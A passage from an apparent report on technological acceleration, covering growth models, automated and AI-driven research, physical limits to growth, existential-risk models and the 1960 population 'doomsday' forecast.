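With 4 units of capital, the economy produces 2, invests 0.4 and loses 0.2 to wear, so its capital grows. With 9 units it produces 3, invests 0.6 and loses 0.45, so its capital still grows, but more slowly. With 16 units it produces 4, invests 0.8 and loses 0.8, so its capital stops growing.

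If people invest 40 percent instead of 20, output ends up at 8, and if they invest 80 percent, it ends up at 16. They can't double that share again, so lasting growth has to come from something else, which in Solow's model is technology. If investment stays at 20 percent but better methods double people's effective work, capital settles at 32 and output at 8. If technology improves by 2 percent a year, output eventually grows by 2 percent a year.

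The negative feedback here is strong because wear rises in proportion to capital, while output rises more slowly. This depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each additional machine adds less output than the last. Kiema (2026), in *Modelling Policy Change in Endogenous Growth Theory*, models a version in which people choose how much to save. With increasing returns to capital, that economy can't reach its steady state unless it starts there.

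But the feedback regulates capital, not innovation. Naudé (2023) explains in *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* that growth in Solow's model declines to zero unless new technology keeps arriving from outside the model. So we can't use the model to determine whether innovation settles into a steady state.

### The idea equation

Paul Romer brought technology inside the model, in work that culminated in a 1990 paper. He started from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Only one factory can use a given machine, but every factory can use the design for it. A simple equation for the production of ideas is

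A′ = δ × L × A^φ

where A is the level of technology, A′ is its improvement per year, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how good they are at research. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, zero if they make no difference, and negative if the easy discoveries are gone and the rest are harder. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

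A′/A = δ × L × A^(φ−1)

- If φ is 1, the case Romer studied, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth.
- If φ is below 1, which Jones proposed in 1995, research productivity falls as technology improves, and steady growth requires more and more researchers.
- If φ is above 1, even a constant number of researchers produces hyperbolic growth and a finite-time singularity.

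In Romer's case, where φ is 1, more researchers should mean faster growth. Kiema points out that American growth has stayed constant or even fallen while the amount of research has risen dramatically. That is hard to reconcile with Romer's case and was a large part of why Jones proposed his version.

Suppose φ is 0.5. When technology quadruples, research productivity halves, so it takes twice as many researchers to keep the same percentage growth. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, it doubles in about 70 years. Technology growing by 2 percent a year quadruples in the same time, so growth can stay at 2 percent. In general, the steady growth rate is the growth rate of researchers divided by 1 − φ.

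This steady state corrects itself. If a burst of discoveries pushes growth to 3 percent, research productivity falls faster than the number of researchers rises, and growth drifts back to 2 percent. This is the kind of negative feedback on innovation itself that the equilibrium reply needed. However, it comes from discoveries getting harder to make, so its strength doesn't depend on whether people are coping with the discoveries already made.

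### When the researchers stop multiplying

The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to technology when the number of researchers grows, stays constant or shrinks. In every case technology initially grows by 2 percent a year.

| φ | Researchers grow by 1 percent a year | Constant number | Researchers shrink by 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Steady growth of 2 percent | Keeps growing, by a falling percentage | Levels off at 4 times the starting level |
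| 1 | Growth rate rises every year | Steady growth of 2 percent | Levels off at 7.4 times the starting level |
| 1.5 | Infinite in year 69 | Infinite in year 100 | Steady growth of 2 percent, but on an unstable balance |

If φ is 0.5 and population growth falls to zero, the number of researchers eventually stops growing too. Technology's growth rate then falls to 1 percent a year after a century and 0.67 percent after two, but its level has no ceiling. It reaches four times its starting level after one century and nine times after two, compared with 7.4 and 55 times under steady growth. Even as the growth rate falls, the amount added each year doubles over the first century.

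A shrinking population is much worse for growth. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to only 100 years of work at the starting level. Technology then approaches a standstill even in Romer's case. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones found that living standards in standard models likewise stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. A country can postpone stagnation by having a larger share of its people do research, but that share can't exceed 100 percent.

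So technological development could stop even if technology has no physical limit and nobody rejects it. It would be enough for people to keep having too few children to replace themselves and for nothing else to take over their role in research.

### How much of the steadiness is assumed

Constant growth with a constant number of researchers requires φ to be exactly 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this case a "knife-edge" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Over short periods, growth is still nearly constant if φ is close to 1. Starting from 2 percent, growth takes a thousand years to halve if φ is 0.95, and a thousand years to become infinite if φ is 1.05. But nobody has a good theoretical reason to expect φ to be that close to 1.

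Jones's version produces steady growth for any φ below 1, but only if the number of researchers grows by a constant percentage forever. That increase comes from population growth, which the model doesn't explain. Its steady growth in technology therefore results largely from the assumption that the population grows steadily.

Naudé says endless growth requires that entrepreneurs have enough incentive to look for new ideas, that population keeps growing, and that research productivity doesn't decline. The last two are closer to alternatives. With φ at 1, growth continues even if population is constant. With φ at 0.5, growth stays steady while research productivity falls, as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. Naudé is right that indefinite growth needs strong assumptions, but slightly overstates how many it needs.

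Kiema instead objects that economists often compare one steady state with another and neglect the transition between them. He cites a model by Atkeson and Burstein in which a permanent 10 percent increase in research staff raises productivity by only 1.6 to 5.2 percent within 20 years, far less than in the long run. Similarly, in the example with φ at 0.5, a 10 percent increase in researchers eventually raises technology by 21 percent, but by less than 4 percent in the first 20 years. An economy could therefore spend several generations away from its steady state, so a proof that growth eventually settles may be a poor guide to the next few decades.

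### Machines that do research

Better technology can make the number of machines grow faster, which it doesn't normally do for human populations. If machines do all the research and their number rises in proportion to technology, L in the idea equation becomes a multiple of A, and the exponent on A rises from φ to φ + 1. With φ at 0.5, the exponent becomes 1.5, so growth that would have faded with a constant number of human researchers instead accelerates toward a singularity.

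Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analyzed this possibility in 2019. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains their results with a simplified example in which technology advances in steps. Each step gives civilization ten times as much energy but takes twice as much research as the step before. If people do the research and the number of researchers doubles every century, each step takes a century.

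Now suppose robots do the research, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many of them. The work needed for each step doubles while the workforce grows tenfold, so each step takes a fifth as long as the last. If the first step takes 100 years, the next three take 20 years, 4 years and less than one year, and infinitely many steps would fit into 125 years. The intervals shrink as they do in West's treadmill, although people in this example don't have to take the next step. If the number of robots less than doubled with each step, the intervals would lengthen.

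The result is very different if machines can do only some of the research. In Clancy's second example, every research task is essential, and each year machines take over 2.3 percent of the tasks that people still do. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones. With population growth of 0.7 percent a year, the number of people on each remaining task grows by 3 percent a year and doubles about every 23 years. Each step needs twice as much work as the last, so each takes about 23 years.

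Machines do 90 percent of the tasks after a century and about 99 percent after two, but each step still takes 23 years. Until every task is automated, growth depends on how quickly people automate tasks, not on how many they have already automated. Automation can also make up for a shrinking population. If the population fell by 1 percent a year, each step would take a little over 50 years, but growth would still be steady.

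### One slow task

Suppose a research project has ten tasks that people do one after another, each taking ten days. The project takes 100 days. If AI does nine of the tasks ten times as fast, it takes 19 days, and if AI does those nine instantly, it takes 10 days. Until AI can also do the tenth task, the project can't go more than ten times as fast, however good AI gets at the other nine.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a more general formula for output Y, given the output Yᵢ of each task:

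Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In the ten-task project, σ is 0.5, so if nine tasks speed up a hundredfold, output rises about ninefold. If σ were 2, output would rise 83-fold, because people could rearrange the work to rely on the fast tasks. In Clancy's example, researchers might run far fewer experiments and analyze far more data. If they could make as many discoveries that way, machines that only analyze data could cause an explosion almost as well as machines that do everything.

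Jones and Tonetti think that σ is well below 1. They estimate that American businesses' productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87 percent lower if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. In their account, faster machines raise output mainly when people use them to automate more tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to find out which tasks firms had automated and when. They call this a "heroic measurement" and describe the draft's numbers as preliminary.

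In their simulations of the future, growth accelerates for at least 50 years because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. So even the best-known argument that bottlenecks limit growth includes a singularity once no slow tasks remain.

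### The case for an explosion

Economists who take explosive growth seriously put more weight on feedback in production than in research. In Solow's model, capital has diminishing returns because the number of workers is limited. That limit would no longer matter if machines could do all the work, including building more machines. In the earlier example, an economy with 4 units of capital produces 2. If output stayed at half of capital as capital grew, investment would add 10 percent to capital each year, wear would remove 5 percent, and the economy would grow by 5 percent a year forever without any new ideas. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing this literature, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not.

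*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedbacks in one model. Progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automated software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if people automate the remaining tasks quickly enough.

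Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each kind of feedback could sustain acceleration alone. The odds, which are judgments rather than estimates from data, are 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

The two sides accept very similar equations but disagree about how quickly the last essential tasks will be automated, and how well other tasks can substitute for them until then. Jones has a good argument for expecting slow change, which is that our desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as the ones people had in the 1970s, yet we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. But everyone in this debate agrees that automating all tasks would be different from automating some of them, so two centuries of partial automation are strong evidence that bottlenecks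 exist but much weaker evidence that they will last.

### Is AI research already feeding itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback within AI research. They define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Their condition extends the one for φ:

φ + (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

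Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. If φ is 0.5, the product of the two effects has to exceed 0.5.

To use the data they have, they rearrange the condition so that three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1. The first is the return to research effort, which they set at 1 because effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how strongly AI ability responds to more efficient algorithms, which they set at 6.5. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The third is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the index, which must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

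Their estimate is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which matches 9 percent per point compounded over 16 points. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, so on this evidence the gains from using AI are not yet large enough to make AI progress accelerate.

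An average over 16 points can hide differences between early and recent points, though. If productivity rose by 30 percent over the first eight points and roughly tripled over the last eight, each recent point was worth about 15 percent, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. In *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

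A feedback below the threshold can still make growth much faster. At 9 percent per point, the three numbers multiply to about 0.6. If that product stayed constant, algorithms would eventually improve 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as they would without the feedback, given the same growth in other inputs. If the product were 0.9, they would improve ten times as fast. Growth would be steady in both cases.

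The feedback could also pass the threshold and then weaken. AI might improve one part of the training process until another part limits progress, like the tenth task in the research project. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its efficiency. Research might also run short of data, or of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) supports this by arguing that more AI labor can't always make up for less able AI. If it could, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, one of the field's leading researchers, which the paper rejects as implausible. Making existing AI cheaper to run therefore can't replace making it capable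 of the tasks it still can't do.

### Adaptation is missing from the equations

In the idea equation, a discovery raises A immediately, without anyone having to retrain, rewrite laws or clean up afterward, and no discovery creates a problem that needs another discovery. Growth models can help us predict g, the pace of innovation in the earlier model of the adaptation gap, but they include nothing that corresponds to a, the speed at which society adapts.

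If all of the 2.5 percent growth in Jones and Tonetti's cautious simulation came from technology, the gap in that model's first example would settle at 0.25 instead of 0.2. A society that manages now would probably survive the larger gap. But on a path to a singularity, no fixed speed of adaptation would be enough to keep up.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss adaptation as a consequence of acceleration but do not include it in their equations. They expect the costs of moving workers between jobs to rise with the speed of change, and they warn that regulators, courts and democratic procedures might lag behind. Clancy also notes that steady growth can hide a lot of upheaval.

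These models could include adaptation as another essential task. A hospital can't use a new treatment until regulators approve it and doctors learn it, so slow adaptation would hold growth down just as slow experiments do, even if everybody wants the technology. Public resistance can slow innovation more directly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

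But Jones points out that weak links may speed up the risks from AI even though they delay its gains. Society gets most of the gains only after machines have taken over nearly all the essential tasks, while somebody with an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great harm by hacking the financial system.

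## Physical limits and the odds of survival

In the growth models, technology can improve by 2 percent a year as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. The models leave out two things that could end technological development anyway. A growing economy could run out of matter and energy, or people could destroy themselves before that happens.

### More economies than atoms

In the blog essay *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky works out how long the world economy could keep growing by 2 percent a year. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support at least three economies as big as today's. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar calculation for 10,000 years and gets 10^19 present-day economies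 per atom.

Even if the galaxy had a million times as many atoms, growth could last only about 700 years longer. Expanding beyond the galaxy wouldn't sustain growth for long either, because the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that.

Energy would limit growth sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about tenfold per century, people would need the sun's entire output within 1,400 years and the output of every star in the galaxy about 1,100 years after that.

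The usual reply is that economic value can grow without using more matter, since a good song uses no more atoms than a bad one. Karnofsky grants that a future civilization might fit several economies the size of today's into each atom. But he thinks this would take a far more radical transformation than anything in human history, and he wouldn't bet on it.

The reply also has to explain nearly all future growth. Suppose people rebuilt the whole galaxy into copies of the Earth, each with an economy like today's. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms and the galaxy at most about 10^70, so this would multiply output by at most 10^20. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach that limit in about 2,300 years. After that, all growth would have to come from getting more value out of the same matter. It is doubtful that value can grow so much faster than the use of matter. If food, energy and materials made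 up only a millionth of the world's spending, about 8,000 people with average incomes could buy all of them, so the owners could charge far more. None of this proves that value has a limit, but it makes endless growth of 2 percent a year very implausible.

### Why invention could continue

The galaxy calculation counts against growth at a constant percentage rate, but not against growth by a constant amount each year. If the economy grew each year by 2 percent of today's output, it would be only 165 times its present size after 8,200 years.

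Inventions also don't have to raise output. People could keep replacing medicines with better ones, or write new programs for the same number of computers, in something like Mill's stationary state. Physics limits some achievements, such as how fast a signal can travel. But people can arrange even a small amount of matter in far more ways than there are atoms in the galaxy, so they would probably run out of useful designs long before possible ones. Growth could also continue for centuries after invention ended, as settlers carried finished technology to other stars.

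The limit is too distant to settle the dispute about the treadmill. Growth could continue at the present rate for about 8,000 more years before reaching it, and Stein's law doesn't predict what will happen in the meantime.

### When efficiency can't keep up

Pueyo identifies a narrower limit that people could reach within a lifetime. He asks how long improvements in efficiency could hold energy use constant while production grows. Under the laws of thermodynamics, every process needs some usable energy.

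Suppose the least energy a process could possibly use is 20 percent of what it uses now, so that its energy cost can fall by at most 80 percent. If production grows by 2.5 percent a year, it is five times as large after 64 years. Total energy use is then unchanged only if each unit takes a fifth as much energy as before, which is already the minimum. In general, the time available is

t = −ln(θ) ÷ r

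where θ is the minimum as a share of the present cost and r is the growth rate of production. With θ at 0.2 and r at 0.025, this gives 64.4 years. From then on, energy use has to grow as fast as production, however clever the engineers are.

Trouble would start much earlier, because each saving becomes harder to find as energy use per unit of production approaches its minimum. In Pueyo's example, the rate of innovation needed to hold total energy use constant doubles within 14 years and becomes infinite after 64.4 years, a finite-time singularity. A society faces this need for ever-faster innovation only if it wants both growing production and constant energy use. With what Pueyo considers ordinary rates of innovation, energy use per unit of production falls by 55 percent in 50 years, and total energy use still rises by 56 percent.

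Pueyo chose 80 percent as an illustration, and says the true margin is hard to estimate and varies between processes. Even if the margin were 99 percent, efficiency could offset growth for at most 184 years. The calculation doesn't rule out further growth if people can find more energy, and it assumes that the economy keeps producing the same mix of goods. Within those limits, it shows convincingly that a society can't rely forever on one kind of innovation to solve a problem that keeps growing.

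### Technological maturity

If every useful capability has a ceiling like this, invention might eventually end. In his technological completion conjecture, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide.

This is plausible, since progress that never stops should eventually reach any finite level, but it could take a very long time. Suppose maturity were a million times the starting level of technology. In the earlier growth example with φ at 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, society would need about 100,000 years to reach it, compared with about 700 years under steady growth of 2 percent. If the number of researchers shrank by 1 percent a year, society would never reach it, even though a little research would always continue.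 Bostrom's condition presumably rules this case out, since research would have ceased for practical purposes.

Perhaps most technological progress will happen in the distant future. Progress comes from thinking, whether by people or computers, and almost all the thinking that will ever happen may happen then. This is a good reason to doubt the common assumption that superintelligent AI would make the remaining discoveries quickly and progress would end soon after it arrived.

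However, later thinking may achieve less, so the amount of thinking alone doesn't determine when most progress happens. If each year of research closed 1 percent of the remaining distance to the ceiling, half of all future progress would happen in the first 69 years, even if research continued for a billion more. In the example that takes 100,000 years, technology reaches half its final level only after about 70,000 years. Whether most progress comes early therefore depends on how quickly discoveries get harder, which we don't know for technologies that nobody has invented.

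A standstill at maturity might not be comfortable, either. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that rapid technological change currently prevents competition from settling on the practices that are best at winning. If technology stopped changing, those practices could take over and last indefinitely, including ones that almost nobody wanted. He suggests that farming spread this way because farmers could support larger populations and take land from hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. If limited resources also stopped incomes from rising, population growth could push people back to subsistence. Society would then have adapted to its technology and closed the adaptation gap, but not in the way people hope it will.

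### How fast the danger has to fall

A civilization reaches maturity only if it survives long enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They call the chance per unit of time the hazard rate. The total of the hazard rates over the whole future is the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of never having a catastrophe is

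e^(−X)

This is above zero only if X is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall toward zero, and fast enough.

In each row of the table, the risk starts at 0.1 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this figure for the present, following the economist Nicholas Stern, but nobody has measured it. They cite a much lower estimate for natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, below one in 870,000 a year, and leave these out of their model.

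| Yearly risk | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 0.1% ÷ (1 + t/100) after t years | 93% | 79% | 63% | 0 |
| Falls by 1 percent a year | 94% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With a constant risk, catastrophe is almost certain within 10,000 years. In the second row, the risk halves in the first century and keeps falling toward zero, but too slowly to stop the chance of survival from shrinking, though that chance is still about 40 percent after a million years. In the last row, nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries, and a civilization that gets through them is probably safe for good.

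### Dangerous levels and dangerous steps

Whether faster innovation makes catastrophe more likely depends on where the danger comes from. A state risk lasts as long as civilization stays at a certain level of technology. An example is the risk of nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist and nothing reliably prevents their use. A transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, as when an experiment might create an uncontrollable pathogen.

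Suppose a dangerous level carries a state risk of 0.1 percent a year. A civilization that takes 200 years to get past it has an 82 percent chance of surviving, and one that takes 100 years has a 90 percent chance. Now suppose the danger comes instead from ten experiments, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 82 percent whether the experiments take a decade or a century, but a civilization that never runs them avoids the danger.

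Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that if all the danger is state risk, and depends only on the level of technology, faster technological development can't increase cumulative risk. A faster civilization passes through the same levels but spends less time at each. This lowers cumulative risk if it would otherwise be finite. If it would otherwise be infinite, a temporary acceleration leaves it infinite, but a permanent one can sometimes make it finite.

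For example, if risk is inversely proportional to the level of technology, the rows of the table describe, in order, three of the steady states from the beginning of the report: a standstill, a steady pace in which technology gains 1 percent of its starting level each year, and steady growth of about 1 percent a year. Of the three, only steady growth offers a chance of permanent survival. A standstill at any level that carries some risk makes catastrophe certain in the long run.

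The proof assumes that every technology speeds up equally, including the protective ones. Without that assumption, the conclusion can reverse. In another of the paper's examples, risk is proportional to technology divided by the square of time, because safety measures improve at the same rate however fast technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of time, survival is possible. If people speed it up so that it grows with time to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. This is very close to the fear behind the treadmill argument, that people can speed up technology without speeding up adaptation.

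### Rich societies and safety

Even with balanced acceleration, survival requires the hazard rate to fall eventually, and technology seems to have raised it so far. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for hope is that people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer. They model a society that can give up some of its potential consumption to reduce the danger:

hazard rate = c × A^α × x^β

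Here A is both the level of technology and the most that people could consume, x is the share they actually consume, and c is a constant. With α at 1 and β at 2, as in the paper's simulation, doubling A lets people either consume twice as much and double the danger, or consume the same as before and halve it.

A planner chooses x to maximize people's expected well-being, giving less weight to the distant future. At first the planner accepts all the danger, because people are poor and extra consumption matters a lot to them. Later, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner gives up some consumption for safety and the danger falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution.

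In the simulation, the danger peaks about 25 years from now and eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, which gives a 65 percent chance of permanent survival from today. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and if it is higher, each doubling adds less than the last. Survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a fairly standard estimate, but economists get such estimates from ordinary choices about saving and risk, which may be a poor guide to how societies would trade consumption against the risk of extinction. With the simulation's values, survival also requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time. A steady pace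 isn't nearly enough, because the planner discounts the future and never improves safety quickly enough.

### When speed itself is dangerous

The effect of speed on transition risk is less clear. Suppose that doubling the pace of innovation multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ, but people need only half as many years to develop the same technologies. If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel and the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 1.5, the yearly risk rises 2.8-fold and the total risk rises by 41 percent. The treadmill argument amounts to the claim that ζ is above 1, because people with a limited capacity to adapt would handle two new dangers worse if they came together than if they came one after the other.

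Good policy can weaken this effect, since greater danger leads the planner to spend more on safety. Once this spending has begun, a brief acceleration raises the total risk only if ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the simulation. That threshold is probably too high, because in the model one safety measure covers any number of experiments. This assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to catch outbreaks early, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy. They say this part of their work is in no sense a thorough study.

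The abstract of the 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth* states that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage from the revision, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), adds that this rate can be finite if faster experimentation raises transition risk more than proportionally. The rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The business newsletter concludes that risk "is outrun", but if the safest rate is finite, a society can also grow too fast.

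### Will anyone buy the safety?

The model has a single planner, while the real world has rival governments and companies. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier version, objects that even rich countries may develop dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. This objection is serious because the United States was already the richest country in the world when it built the first nuclear weapons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that people will lock in the values of a powerful AI before they realize that consumption increases the danger, and so never pay for safety.

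Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal. They stress that their argument doesn't count against regulating dangerous technologies, because growth helps in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. In an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone, catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

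The forum thread *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raises another objection, that the danger may be low now and very high later, so stagnation might be better than growing through the period of high risk, or "risk mountain". Suppose stagnation means a constant risk of 0.01 percent a year, while growth means a 50 percent chance of surviving the dangerous period and complete safety afterward. Stagnation gives a 90 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years, but only a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000. Someone who cares mostly about the next thousand years should then choose stagnation, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's theorem doesn't show otherwise, because it concerns survival forever.

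Technological development may also never reach a point where civilization is safe. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions with which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. If a million people were able to follow such a recipe, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly risk would be 0.1 percent. With a hundred million people, it would be nearly 10 percent. Halting research after a recipe was discovered would not remove the danger, because people would still know it.

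Nielsen thinks people will probably discover recipes for ruin if science continues under present institutions, though he admits he doesn't argue for this in detail. He also notes that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on what defenses exist when people discover it. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to one that is already immune. The order in which technologies arrive may therefore matter more than how quickly they arrive overall.

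### How a dangerous treadmill ends

Suppose that each round of a treadmill has a 5 percent chance of ending fatally because people don't find the innovation they need in time. The chance of surviving 14 rounds is then slightly below 50 percent. If every round lasted 50 years, the 14 rounds would take 700 years. If the rounds started at 50 years but shrank like the cycles derived from the growth of cities, they would take only about 170 years.

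The treadmill could end well if people slowed it down or became better at handling each round before a catastrophe occurred. It could also end because nobody was left to innovate. A proof that innovation can't keep accelerating forever is compatible with both outcomes, so it doesn't show that society will reach an equilibrium before a catastrophe.

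## Has innovation been speeding up? Long-run measurements

Nobody kept a record of innovation for most of history, so researchers have used proxies they can estimate over long periods, mainly population and economic output. For recent decades, they can also count patents and researchers and track AI systems' test scores.

A one-time rise in the growth rate is easy to mistake for continuing acceleration in any of these records. If growth rises from 1 to 2 percent a year and stays there, the doubling time shortens once, from 70 years to 35, and growth is then steady at the new rate. For a while afterward, the record looks much like hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

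### A population forecast for November 2026

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow a population's growth, as it does for the deer on their island. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people might be an exception. Because people can communicate, they can form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then live better and grow faster. They wrote this as

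dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the number of people and a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. The data were 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit had k at 0.99, which makes the percentage growth rate almost proportional to the population. Solving the equation gives

N = 179 billion ÷ τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until the singularity. Each time the remaining years halve, the population roughly doubles.

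The best-fitting date for the singularity was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. That day is a Friday, which the paper's title includes as a joke. Princepe and colleagues misquote the date as 26 November. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), von Foerster didn't really believe that the population would become infinite, and used the equation to show that accelerating growth leads to trouble.

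The curve fitted the past well, with a typical error of about 7 percent. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran it backward and found that the first human would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so they knew that the equation failed far enough into the past.

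The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Middle of the year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The actual population stayed ahead of the forecast for a generation. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still ahead in 1994. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says that it began to fall behind in about 1993, while the research blog post *End of the world in 2026?* dates this to around 2000. This small disagreement probably comes from different population data. The table's figure for 2026 is from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), and the U.S. Census Bureau's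 *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion.

### Why the population curve broke

The population growth rate started to fall well before the total dropped below the curve. Statistics Times' *World population* (2025) puts the peak at 2.28 percent in 1963, when the formula implied only about 1.6 percent. By 2000 the actual rate was about 1.3 percent a year, compared with the 3.8 percent the formula implied. By mid-2026 the actual rate was 0.83 percent, and the formula implied 268 percent.

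In the equation, people who live better have more surviving children, which was roughly true for most of history. But in the countries that industrialized first, people began having fewer children as they got richer. A study of long-run growth by the foundation Open Philanthropy dates this change to about 1880. World population growth kept rising for several more decades, mostly because death rates in poorer countries fell before birth rates did.

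Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed stopping the growth with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population constant, though they thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to build. They calculated that people would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little more than two children per family, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Some governments, above all China's, did use force, but in many countries couples chose smaller families as incomes rose and schooling and contraception spread. The population is still growing because people live longer and many of those born in the years of fast growth are now having children. The Census Bureau expects it to peak at 10.6 billion in 2092.

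This is one of the best cases for the equilibrium reply. A positive feedback supported by two thousand years of data gave way to a negative one without a collapse. Nobody could have found the negative feedback by studying the population curve. However, it regulates the number of people, not the number of inventions, and people may have fewer children for reasons that don't apply to research.

A failed date for the singularity also doesn't refute every hyperbola. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that moving the singularity to around 2100 and raising k to 1.17 still gives a reasonable fit. But if the date can always be moved, the hyperbola is hard to refute and not much use as a forecast.

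### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains the same curve differently. Each person has some chance of inventing something, and everybody can use the result, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Among people living near subsistence, better technology raises the population rather than incomes. The population's percentage growth rate should therefore be proportional to its size. If a population of 200 million grows by 0.05 percent a year, one of 400 million should grow by 0.1 percent.

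Kremer tested this with population estimates that begin a million years ago. The population's growth rate did rise roughly in proportion to its size until the 1960s. His second test compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have developed the best technology and supported the densest population.

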